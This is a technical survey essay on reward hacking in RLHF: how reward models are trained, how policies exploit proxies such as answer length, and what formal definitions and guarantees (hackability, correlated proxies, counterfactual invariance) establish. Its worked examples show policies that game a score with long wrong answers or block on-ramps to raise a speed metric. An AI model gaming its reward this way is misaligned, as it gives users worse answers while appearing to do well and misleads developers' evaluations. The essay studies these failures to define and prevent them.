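# Reward hacking defined by spurious features, and what proofs against it can establish

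## How a reward model is trained and how a policy can exploit it

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score meant to measure how good the answer is. Developers of large language models fit the reward model to human judgements, then use it to train a language model or to pick among its answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its best-known failure is reward hacking, in which the language model produces answers that score highly without being good. One formal account attributes this failure to spurious features, which are properties, such as length, that accompany quality in the training data without causing it. Researchers have also proved theorems meant to guarantee protection against reward hacking under stated conditions.

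### From comparisons to scores

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the procedure into collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimising the policy. The policy is the model that produces answers, treated as a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. Before optimisation it is called the base policy, and it is usually a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. The base policy produces two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better one to form a preference pair. Developers collect comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

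To turn comparisons into scores, most developers use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It ties the chance that answer A beats answer B to the difference between their scores, r(A) − r(B):

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being the winner, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all pairs. A pair's loss is 0.13 if the model scores the winner 2 points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scores the winner 2 points below. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

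The loss depends only on differences between scores, so the absolute level of a score has no meaning. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a given prompt would leave the predicted preferences unchanged. This formulation still dominates practice, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). *RRC* (2026) discusses these scalar models alongside an alternative, generative reward models, which output their judgments as text.

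### Three ways to use the labels

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The training algorithm raises the probability of high-scoring answers and charges a penalty for leaving the base policy, so that it maximises

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ base policy).

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and chi-squared divergence both use the ratio of the new policy's probability for an answer to the base policy's. KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over answers drawn from the new policy. Chi-squared divergence is the average of the ratio itself over the same answers, minus one.

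Suppose the base policy gives a short answer 90% of the time and a long one 10%, and the new policy gives each half the time. The ratios of new to base probability are 0.56 and 5, the KL divergence is 0.51 and the chi-squared divergence is 1.78. If the base policy instead gives the long answer 1% of the time, KL rises to 1.61, about three times as much, while chi-squared rises to 24.3, nearly fourteen times as much. Chi-squared divergence is far more sensitive to a policy that puts a lot of probability on answers the base policy hardly ever gave. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the form of chi-squared divergence given here. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses half that value, which would be 0.89 in the first case.

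The choice of penalty matters because a KL penalty restrains a policy only weakly, as Huang and colleagues prove. If the largest possible reward is ten times β, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply an answer's probability by a factor of order e^10, about 22,000. Adding chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty limits the factor to around 11.

Best-of-n selection does not change the policy. The base policy produces n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the top one. The selected answers also follow a new distribution, whose distance from the base policy grows with n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula researchers had long treated as exact. In the paper's counterexample, there are two equally likely answers, one better than the other.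 Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2^n, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n becomes, while the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution of the penalised objective above: the best policy gives each answer its base probability multiplied by e^(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, that equation expresses the score through the policy:

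score = β × log(policy's probability / base policy's probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term is hard to compute, but it cancels in the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on that difference. DPO therefore replaces the score with the log-ratio and fits the policy directly to the labels, so the policy also serves as an implicit reward model. The policy still depends on the labels, and it can learn a misleading regularity in them just as a separate scalar reward model could.

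### True reward, label and score

The true reward is how good an answer is by the designer's intended standard, and nobody observes it directly. The label is the recorded judgement that one answer is better than another. The score is the reward model's output. A score or hand-written rule that someone optimises in place of the true reward is called a proxy reward.

Labels can differ from the true reward because of random noise or systematic error. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model as the true reward and randomly drew 300,000 labels from it according to the Bradley–Terry formula; 33.6% differed from the model's noiseless labels. More data averages out this noise but does not correct systematic error. Casper and colleagues stress that the training signal is human approval, which people can give to the wrong thing.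 They describe an experiment in which annotators watched two-dimensional images of a robotic hand that was meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, where the annotators could not tell that it had failed.

Length can enter at any of these points. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously mistake longer answers for better ones, in which case length causes the label and has no effect on the true reward. But *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people sometimes ask for a long, detailed answer, and then length is part of what makes the answer good. Length may also cause neither the label nor the true reward and only correlate with something that does. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found that the longer answer won slightly more often than not in every preference dataset it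 examined, which is consistent with all three possibilities. Whether length is spurious therefore depends on whether the target is the label or the true reward, and on the standard used to determine that target.

### A long wrong answer against a short right one

In a small invented example, the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of length. Annotators compare two answers, pick the correct one if exactly one is correct, and toss a coin otherwise. Correctness is the causal feature for both the label and the true reward, and length is spurious for both.

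In the training data, nevertheless, 80% of the 400-word answers are correct and only 40% of the 100-word ones are. When a long answer is paired at random with a short one, the long one is correct in six out of seven pairs that have exactly one correct answer. Across all these pairs, the rule "choose the longer answer" agrees with 70% of the labels. A reward model that cannot always tell right answers from wrong ones therefore gains accuracy by using length.

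Take the simplest score that leans this way:

score = correctness + 0.2 × (length in hundreds of words).

Comparing right answers with wrong ones in the training data doesn't reveal the fault. The two answers in each pair differ in length by at most 300 words, worth 0.6, while correctness is worth 1, so the score always ranks the right answer first. But a wrong answer of 700 words scores 1.4, which is higher than the 1.2 for a right answer of 100 words.

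To see how a policy exploits the gap, suppose the base policy answers a prompt with the short right answer 50% of the time, a short wrong answer (score 0.2) 45% of the time, and the 700-word wrong answer 5% of the time. Best-of-n selection then behaves as follows.

| n | Average score | Chance that the chosen answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 50% |
| 4 | 1.20 | 77% |
| 16 | 1.31 | 44% |
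| 64 | 1.39 | 4% |

Selecting the highest-scoring answer from a few samples filters out short wrong answers. When there are many samples, the rare long wrong answer is almost always among them and gets selected. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same weakness. The optimal policy is right 78% of the time at β = 0.2, but only 15% of the time when the penalty is reduced to β = 0.05.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the true reward, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose and then fell under both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. In their runs, a KL penalty worked much like early stopping and brought no measurable gain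 in the large model's score at a given KL, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. More labels help, but slowly. In newer experiments by Aouad and colleagues, the peak gain rose in line with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises that square root from 2.5 to 3.6.

Real reward models also trade correctness against length, though not always in the same direction as the invented model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) prepared three answers to each of a set of grade-school math questions: a correct one averaging 171 words, a wrong one averaging 184, and the correct one padded to about 477. An older reward model did no better than chance at telling the first two apart, but it usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models erred the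 other way and could score a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think they overcorrected.

Penalizing length does not solve the problem either. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) subtracted points for length while training a small language model. The answers got shorter, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions.

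### The four parts of a guarantee

A theorem about reward hacking has assumptions, a set of cases it covers, a conclusion, and a bound of some size. For example, the best-of-n theorem of Beirami and colleagues assumes that each prompt has finitely many possible answers and that no two of them share a score. It covers every n, every prompt and every scoring function that meets those conditions. The conclusion is that the KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound can be far larger than the actual divergence, as the two-answer example shows. The theorem does not involve the true reward, so a policy can satisfy it and still return long wrong answers.

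Huang and colleagues modify DPO and prove a guarantee closer to what a developer wants. It limits how far the resulting policy's true reward can fall below that of any chosen comparison policy, once β is tuned for that comparison. The proof assumes that the base policy produced the answers in the data, that the set of candidate policies contains the ideal one, and that the implicit scores stay within a fixed range. It also assumes that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward as the score. This last assumption matters because, if annotators favour length, the guarantee applies to a reward that already includes length.

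Then there is the size. Leaving constants aside, the limit is

V × e^(2R) × √(C × log(|Π|/δ) / n).

Here R is the largest possible true reward, V (at least R) is the range of the implicit scores, n is the number of labelled pairs, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and C measures coverage, or how well the data represent the comparison policy's answers. If R is 5, the best possible answer beats the worst 99.3% of the time. No policy can then fall short by more than 5, so a limit above 5 is vacuous, meaning that it excludes nothing. Even if V equals R, and C, the logarithm and the hidden constant are all 1, the limit drops below 5 only when n passes e^20, about 485 million labelled pairs. If R is 1, the best answer beats the worst only 73% of the time, and 55 pairs are enough to bring the limit below 1.

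## Definitions that compare the proxy with the true reward

Two leading definitions of reward hacking compare only the true reward and proxy reward that policies earn, without mentioning length or any other feature of an answer. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether the two rewards ever rank two policies in opposite orders. Laidlaw and colleagues ask whether optimising the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy.

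### Two policies in opposite orders

Write J_true(π) for the average true reward of a policy π, and J_proxy(π) for its average proxy reward. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

A proxy reward and a true reward are an unhackable pair on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another never raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. The pair can still be unhackable if two policies earn the same proxy reward but different true rewards, or the same true reward but different proxy rewards.

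The definition deliberately leaves out how training gets from one policy to another, because reinforcement learning often stops at policies that are not optimal, and a better training method can then change the behaviour abruptly. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel and exceeded earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. If a pair is unhackable, no step between policies in the set, however abrupt, can raise the proxy reward and lower the true one.

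"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" uses a household robot as its main example. The robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cleaning each room is worth 1 in true reward. The designer might leave the kitchen out of the reward function, so that the proxy rewards for the three rooms are 1, 1 and 0, or leave out both the bedroom and the kitchen, so that they are 1, 0 and 0. The robot has eight policies, one for each set of rooms it could clean, including the empty set.

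| Rooms cleaned | True reward (1, 1, 1) | Proxy (1, 1, 0) | Proxy (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy 1, 1, 0 is unhackable because the robot never earns more by cleaning fewer rooms. It earns at most 1 for one room, 1 or 2 for two rooms, and 2 for all three. The proxy 1, 0, 0 is hackable because the robot earns 1 for cleaning only the attic and nothing for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which together have twice the attic's true reward.

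A proxy that ignores differences in value between rooms can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms have true rewards of 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen's true reward is 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because the attic and bedroom together get more proxy reward than the kitchen alone (2 versus 1) but less true reward (2.5 versus 3).

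### Why randomness makes almost every proxy hackable

The proxy 1, 1, 0 passes the test only because each policy is a fixed list of rooms. Suppose the robot can act at random. One policy always cleans just the attic, which earns 1 under both rewards. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. Its true reward averages 1.9 and its proxy reward 0.9. The second policy is better by the true reward and worse by the proxy, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

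Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly every proxy has this problem. Their theorem needs three terms. A reward function is trivial on a policy set if every policy in the set earns the same average reward. Two reward functions are equivalent if they put the policies in the same order, ties included. A policy set is open if, for each policy in it, all policies with sufficiently similar action probabilities are in it as well. The theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions:

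On any policy set that contains an open set, two non-trivial reward functions that form an unhackable pair are equivalent.

The proof relies on visit counts. A policy's visit count for an action in a state is the expected number of times the policy takes that action there, with later times counting for less. Average reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the visit count, so it is linear in the visit counts.

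A language model answering one prompt is the simplest case, since the visit counts are the probabilities of the answers. With three possible answers, every policy is a point in a triangle. Policies with the same average true reward lie on a straight line, and the lines for different reward values are parallel. The proxy reward has its own family of parallel lines.

Each policy that gives all three answers some probability lies on one line where the true reward is constant and on one line where the proxy reward is constant. If the lines cross, they divide the surrounding policies into four wedges, and in one wedge the proxy reward is higher and the true reward lower than at the original policy. Any open set around that policy contains policies in this wedge, so the pair of rewards is hackable. An unhackable pair must therefore have parallel lines. The two rewards must also increase in the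 same direction, or every step that raised one would lower the other. Under these conditions, both rewards put all policies in the same order. With more answers or states, higher-dimensional planes replace the lines, and linearity extends the shared order from the small open set to the whole policy set.

The result still applies if a designer considers only policies within a small margin of the best, or only policies that nearly always take the same action in each state, because both sets contain open sets. For a language model that answers single prompts, equivalence means that the score equals the true reward times a positive constant that is the same for every prompt, plus possibly a term that depends only on the prompt. Hardly any learned reward model could meet that condition exactly.

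### Finite policy sets and the 2026 correction

The result is different for finite policy sets, such as the robot's eight fixed lists. Skalse and colleagues state that every reward function then has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, as long as at least two policies in the set have different visit counts.

The proof finds the partner by gradually changing the true reward into its negative, which eventually reverses every strict comparison between policies. Average rewards change smoothly, so two policies must tie before they swap places. Stopping at the first new tie gives a reward function under which some policies that the true reward ranks differently are equal, but no ranking is reversed. In the robot example, lowering the kitchen's reward from 1 keeps the proxy unhackable until that reward falls below 0. At exactly 0, the proxy is 1, 1, 0.

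The argument fails if the reward function at the first tie is trivial. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (May 2026) showed that this happens whenever the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. The difference in average reward between any two policies is then a multiple of one shared number, so when one difference reaches zero, they all do. Every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent reward functions is hackable on such a set of policies.

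The original theorem is false for any set of two policies, because their visit counts are always collinear. Given a reward function that ranks one policy higher, a second reward function is trivial if it makes them tie, equivalent if it keeps the same order, and hackable if it reverses the order, so the partner described in the theorem cannot exist. The corrected theorem adds the condition that the visit counts must not be collinear.

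*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* correctly treats the omission as minor, because the robot's eight policies satisfy the extra condition, as do any three policies that each always give one answer, different from the other two. The paper also reproves the theorem about open sets without assuming linearity, by comparing the directions in which a small change of policy raises each average reward.

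However, the existence theorem is of little practical help to a developer. It shows that some unhackable proxy exists, but the construction starts from the true reward, which nobody has.

### A hackable score with a perfect optimum

A pair can be hackable even when optimising the proxy fully would produce an ideal policy. The invented score from the previous section, correctness + 0.2 × (length in hundreds of words), is an example if answers can only be 100 or 400 words long. Right answers then score 1.2 or 1.8 and wrong ones 0.2 or 0.8. Every right answer outscores every wrong one, so the policy with the highest average score always answers correctly.

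One policy always gives the short right answer, and another always writes 400 words and is right 90% of the time. Moving from the first to the second lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.9 but raises the average score from 1.2 to 1.7, so the pair of reward functions is hackable.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict" and suggest ignoring reversals in which the true reward differs by less than some tolerance. This score would still be hackable under a small tolerance, because a policy that writes 400 words and is right only 41% of the time averages 1.21, just above the 1.2 for short answers that are always right.

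Whether the reversal matters depends on how the developer optimises. Best-of-n selection compares single answers, so it would never pick a wrong answer over a right one here. A training run that made every answer longer but lost some accuracy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues therefore propose that future work weight policies by how likely training is to reach them. They add that a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward can make a pair hackable but is usually no cause for worry, because training is unlikely to reach it. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

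They nevertheless conclude that, because learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable", developers should use them to train a policy in a controlled setting and validate that policy before deploying it. The same reasoning applies to a reward for a narrow task when it is considered as a proxy for the designer's wider values.

The advice to validate is sensible, but hackability only weakly supports it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that we cannot tell from a pair's hackability whether optimisation will produce a beneficial or detrimental policy. The 100-or-400-word score and the proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic are both hackable. Optimising the word-count score can produce a perfect policy, while a robot optimising the attic proxy has no reason to clean the other two rooms. An unhackable proxy would be a safeguard,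 but almost none exist once policies can randomise freely.

### A proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy

According to Laidlaw and colleagues, a definition of reward hacking should separate reasonable proxies from functions that were never closely related to the true reward. It should also specify a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred.

They motivate the first requirement with a proxy equal to minus the true reward. Optimising this proxy would minimise the true reward, but they argue that this is not reward hacking because the function was never a good proxy. The second requirement excludes mediocre results, since optimising a reasonable proxy rarely gives the best possible policy. They would say a language model was reward hacking if it gave nonsensical answers that scored highly, but not if its answers were merely unremarkable.

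They use the base policy to meet both requirements. Laidlaw, in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk about the paper, explained that this policy represents the behaviour that the designer had in mind when writing the reward, or the behaviour that supplied the data for learning it. A reward function qualifies as a proxy if its correlation r with the true reward, over the states and actions that the base policy visits, is greater than zero:

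r = E_base[(proxy − J_proxy(base)) × (true − J_true(base))] / (σ_proxy × σ_true).

Here E_base is the average over the base policy's visits, and σ_proxy and σ_true are the standard deviations of the two rewards over the same visits. A proxy equal to minus the true reward has r = −1, so it is ruled out.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for such a proxy has less true reward than the base policy:

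J_true(π) < J_true(base).

The proxy is hackable if this is true of an optimal policy for it. This definition of "hackable" is much narrower than that of Skalse and colleagues. A policy that raises the proxy reward but earns less true reward than the base policy does form a reversed pair with the base policy in their sense. But the definition here counts only comparisons with the base policy, and only losses that result from optimising the proxy.

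In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The true reward is minus the total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate under normal driving because faster traffic usually means shorter commutes. But a policy optimised for average speed blocks the on-ramps to the highway, so cars already on the highway move freely while those on the ramps wait indefinitely. The true reward falls far below that of ordinary driving.

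The definition also handles the previous section's example well, where the base policy gives the 700-word wrong answer only 5% of the time. The score's correlation with the true reward is 0.87, so it qualifies as a proxy. The policy that maximizes the score always gives the long wrong answer, so the proxy is hackable. Best-of-n selection stays above the base policy's 50% up to n = 13 and counts as reward hacking from n = 14.

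### How much depends on the base policy

Under this definition, whether optimising the same reward model counts as reward hacking can depend on the base policy. Suppose the base policy gives the long wrong answer 45% of the time and the short wrong one 5%. The correlation falls to −0.16. Optimising the score still takes the policy from half right to always wrong, but this no longer counts as reward hacking, because the score no longer counts as a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues could fairly reply that a designer who looked at this base policy's answers would have seen that the score was bad. Still, the reward model scores length too highly in both cases, and only the first counts as reward hacking.

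A high correlation also doesn't ensure that a proxy is safe to optimize. If the base policy never gives the long wrong answer, and splits its answers equally between short right and short wrong ones, the correlation is exactly 1. The optimal policy for the score is still always wrong, provided that training can reach the long answer. Laidlaw and colleagues allow this deliberately because they want to include proxies that diverge badly from the true reward on behaviour the base policy rarely or never shows, since that is how realistic failures happen.

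Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build a training method on the definition and encounter the same gap. They train a policy against the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation with the proxy. The correlation does not constrain the true reward for actions the base policy never takes, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad. The correlation establishes that the proxy was reasonable to begin with, but the proxy's failure can come entirely from answers that the correlation did not cover.

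The definition is also hard to apply to language models, because the correlation is computed across answers to different prompts, while preference training doesn't determine the level of the scores on each prompt. Suppose two questions are equally common, and the base policy gets the easy one right 90% of the time and the hard one right 10% of the time. A reward model that scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0 has a correlation of 1 with the true reward. Subtracting 5 from every score on the easy question lowers the correlation to −0.71. The reward model still predicts the same preferences, and its optimal policy is still always right, but it no longer counts as a proxy under the definition. The definition needs a rule for setting the level of the scores on each prompt before it can distinguish one learned reward model from another.

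### Where to put the threshold

A policy can also lose much of its possible gain without falling below the base policy. In the best-of-n example, the chance of a right answer falls steadily from 77% at n = 4 to 51% at n = 13, yet none of this decline counts as reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues report a pandemic simulation in which the base policy's true reward was −12.26 and a policy trained directly on the true reward reached −2.65. A policy that optimised the proxy and ended at −12 would not count as reward hacking either, although it would have missed nearly all of the available improvement.

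Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use a stricter standard for a related idea, calling a proxy misspecified if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the best possible policy. This test detects forgone gains, but it also includes every proxy whose optimal policy falls slightly short of the best. Marklund and colleagues argue that falling short of the optimum does not show that a policy did harm, because a policy can be far from optimal and still much better than nothing.

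They also criticise the use of the base policy as a threshold. The person applying the definition chooses the base policy, and if it is very good, another policy can do worse and still be beneficial. A single threshold also provides no scale, so a policy slightly worse than the base policy and a disastrous one both count equally as reward hacking.

Marklund and colleagues propose two reference points for measuring catastrophe. The baseline value is the true reward if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value is the true reward of events unrelated to human preferences, such as a world in a random state. In their small grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that brings the value down to 3.9 has removed half the value that would exist without it.

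This scale measures something different from Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold. A developer who already has a working base policy and wants to know whether optimisation made it worse would naturally compare the optimised policy with the base policy. But that comparison is a poor measure of how much harm the optimised policy does, or of how good a policy the developer could have had.

### The same scores for different reasons

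Hackability and the correlated-proxy definition depend only on the rewards that policies earn. If two reward models give the same scores, both definitions therefore classify them the same way, even if the models compute the scores differently.

Suppose the 700-word wrong answer in the example is also the only one with a confident tone. One reward model adds points for length, and another adds the same number of points for confidence. Both give the three answers scores of 1.2, 0.2 and 1.4, so they correlate equally with the true reward, and the same policy exploits both. But training the policy to write shorter answers would fix the problem with the first model and might not fix it with the second, where a short, confident, wrong answer could still score highly.

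The definitions do not involve the labels either. Annotators may have favoured long answers, or they may have judged every answer correctly while the reward model picked up length as a shortcut. The scores could be identical in both cases, but the developer would need to correct the labels only in the first. To tell these cases apart, a definition has to refer to the answers' features and to whether each feature makes an answer better or only tends to accompany good answers in the training data.

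## The definition by spurious features

The definition by spurious features relies on edits that change one feature of an answer and leave the others alone. Such an edit can be used to distinguish the reward model that adds points for length from the one that adds points for a confident tone. If someone cuts the 700-word wrong answer to 100 words and keeps its tone, the score from the length model falls from 1.4 to 0.2, while the score from the tone model stays at 1.4.

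### A reversal produced by spurious features alone

The definition needs a target judgement, either the label or the true reward. Changing a causal feature of an answer changes the target. A spurious feature correlates with the target in the training data but does not cause it. Here c denotes an answer's causal features, s its spurious features and r(c, s) its score. The target depends only on c.

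A reward model is open to hacking through spurious features if some prompt has two answers, A and B, such that

- A is better than B by the target,
- A scores higher than B, and
- changing only the spurious features of one of them makes B score higher than A.

The invented score, correctness + 0.2 × (length in hundreds of words), can be hacked through length, because padding a 100-word wrong answer to more than 600 words makes it score higher than a 100-word right one. If answers could only be 100 or 400 words long, padding could not make a wrong answer outscore a right one.

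Researchers usually state the idea more loosely. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes reward hacking as giving high scores for attributes that correlate with response quality but do not cause it. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, give the example of a maths solution whose score changes substantially when only its length changes. They don't specify how large a change counts, and the reversal condition is one way to set that threshold. Fein and colleagues come close to this condition in their work on maths answers. They want length to make no difference when correctness is fixed, without making scores unrelated to length in general, so that extra words alone never lead a reward model to score a wrong answer above a correct one.

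The second condition keeps the definition narrow. A reward model that scored every wrong answer above every right one, regardless of length, would be useless, but it would not be hackable through length.

### Counterfactual invariance and the graph behind CausalRM

The simplest way to rule out such reversals is to make the score ignore spurious features altogether. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, formalised this requirement for text classifiers. Let Z be a variable that should not affect a prediction, and let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had taken the value z, with everything else the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

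f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

except in cases that have probability zero. *Beyond Reward Hacking* applies this condition to reward models: X becomes the prompt and answer together, f becomes the score, and Z is a spurious feature such as length.

Invariance is stricter than the absence of reversals. The invented score is not invariant even when answers can only be 100 or 400 words long, because a longer answer still earns more points.

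Yang and colleagues start from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. In their graph, the prompt and answer determine two sets of features, z^c (causal) and z^nc (non-causal), and both have arrows to the predicted reward r. They want the arrow from z^c, but the arrow from z^nc is the source of reward hacking, and their method, CausalRM, aims to remove it. Their stated goal is that r should be statistically independent of z^nc. They restate this as the score being insensitive to non-causal attributes.

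These two statements are not equivalent, even in their own graph. The prompt and answer determine both sets of features, so the two sets can correlate. Removing the arrow from z^nc to r still leaves a path from z^nc back to the prompt and answer, then through z^c to r. A reward model that ignores length can therefore give longer answers higher scores on average because the longer answers are better.

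### Invariance, independence and correct ranking

A small example shows how much the conditions differ. Let c and s be standard normal variables with correlation p, and let the true reward be c. The two features correlate only because they share a cause. For instance, more knowledge of a subject may make a policy's answers both more accurate and longer.

The score c − p × s has covariance p − p = 0 with s, and because c and s are jointly normal, the score is independent of s. But an edit that raises s by 1 and leaves c unchanged lowers the score by p. The score c, by contrast, does not change under such an edit, even though it has correlation p with s.

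The table uses p = 0.5 and adds two scores. Its last column gives the share of randomly drawn pairs that each score orders correctly.

| Score | Effect of raising s by 1 | Correlation with s | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| c − 0.5s | −0.5 | 0 | 83% |
| c + 0.5s | +0.5 | 0.76 | 89% |
| −c | 0 | −0.50 | 0% |

Neither invariance nor independence guarantees correct ranking. The score −c is invariant but ranks every pair wrong, and the independent score is less accurate than c + 0.5s, which rewards the spurious feature.

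The independent score can also be hacked. An answer with c = 1 and s = 0 scores 1, and a worse answer with c = 0 and s = 0 scores 0. Lowering the worse answer's s to −3 raises its score to 1.5. If s is length, this reward model scores short answers too highly. Fein and colleagues found a similar fault in the overcorrected reward models they tested, but did not trace it to an independence condition.

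Independence also depends on the set of answers examined. If a new policy removes the correlation between c and s, so that p becomes 0, the score c − 0.5s has a correlation of −0.45 with s, even though the reward model has not changed. Invariance depends only on the scoring function and the edits, so changing the policy does not affect it.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found the same confusion in how people measure reward models. The obvious way to test sensitivity to an attribute is to compare the average scores of answers with and without it. This comparison can show a large effect even if the reward model is completely insensitive to the attribute, as it would for the score c. They propose measuring the average change in score when only that attribute changes.

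Reber and colleagues approximate such a change by asking a language model to rewrite answers. The model also corrects typos and makes other unrequested changes, so they rewrite each answer twice, once to switch the attribute and once to switch it back, and compare the two rewritten versions. Both versions contain these side effects, which cancel on average. Their proof assumes that the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and that they add to the score without interacting with the attribute. An average effect of zero is weaker than invariance, because flattery could raise the scores of wrong answers and lower those of right ones by the same amount.

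### How little independence says about invariance

Fawkes and Evans (2023) prove in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that no set of independence conditions limits how often a score changes when the spurious feature changes. Passing an independence test therefore does not show that a score is even nearly invariant.

The argument builds on a case with two yes-or-no variables. Suppose half of all flattering answers and half of all plain answers get a high score, so score and flattery are independent. In one world, half the answers score high with or without flattery, and the other half score low either way. In a second world, half the answers score high only if they flatter, and the other half only if they don't. Both worlds produce the same statistics, but adding or removing flattery never changes a score in the first world and always changes it in the second.

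The converse needs a qualification, which explains why the invariant score c is not independent of s. Fawkes and Evans show that an invariant score is independent of the spurious feature after adjustment for whatever makes the two correlate. In the example, if knowledge of the subject is the only common cause of c and s, they are independent among answers from policies with the same knowledge. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of adjustment to reward models that score steps of reasoning. It attributes high scores for illogical reasoning mainly to confounding features of the text, and corrects the scores by backdoor adjustment, a standard method that compares cases with the same value of the confounder and then averages over its values.

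Veitch and colleagues derive different independence conditions for different causal structures. If the text causes the label, as when readers decide whether a review is helpful, and a common cause links the label to the spurious feature, an invariant score must be independent of that feature. If the label causes the text, as when a film's star rating shapes what the reviewer writes, the score must be independent of the feature among texts with the same label. Enforcing the wrong condition can do harm, as in one of their experiments where product type shaped the review and enforcing unconditional independence made a classifier more sensitive to edits that swapped positive and negative adjectives.

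These results assume that the part of the text unaffected by the spurious feature is statistically independent of it. Veitch and colleagues call this assumption the main limitation of their work and say their procedure discards too much information when a common cause links the two. The normal example has such a common cause.

### What the MMD penalty enforces

*Beyond Reward Hacking* trains reward models with a penalty based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Computing it means finding the function in a chosen family whose average differs most between the two distributions, then squaring that difference. With a suitable family, MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical.

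The method sorts answers into bins by length, or by whatever feature the developer wants to neutralise, and compares the distribution of scores in every pair of bins. Training minimises

preference loss + λ × (sum of the MMDs over all pairs of bins),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty rewards independence between the score and the binned feature. The paper acknowledges that independence is "merely a necessary condition" for invariance, and hopes that enforcing it will steer the reward model towards an invariant score.

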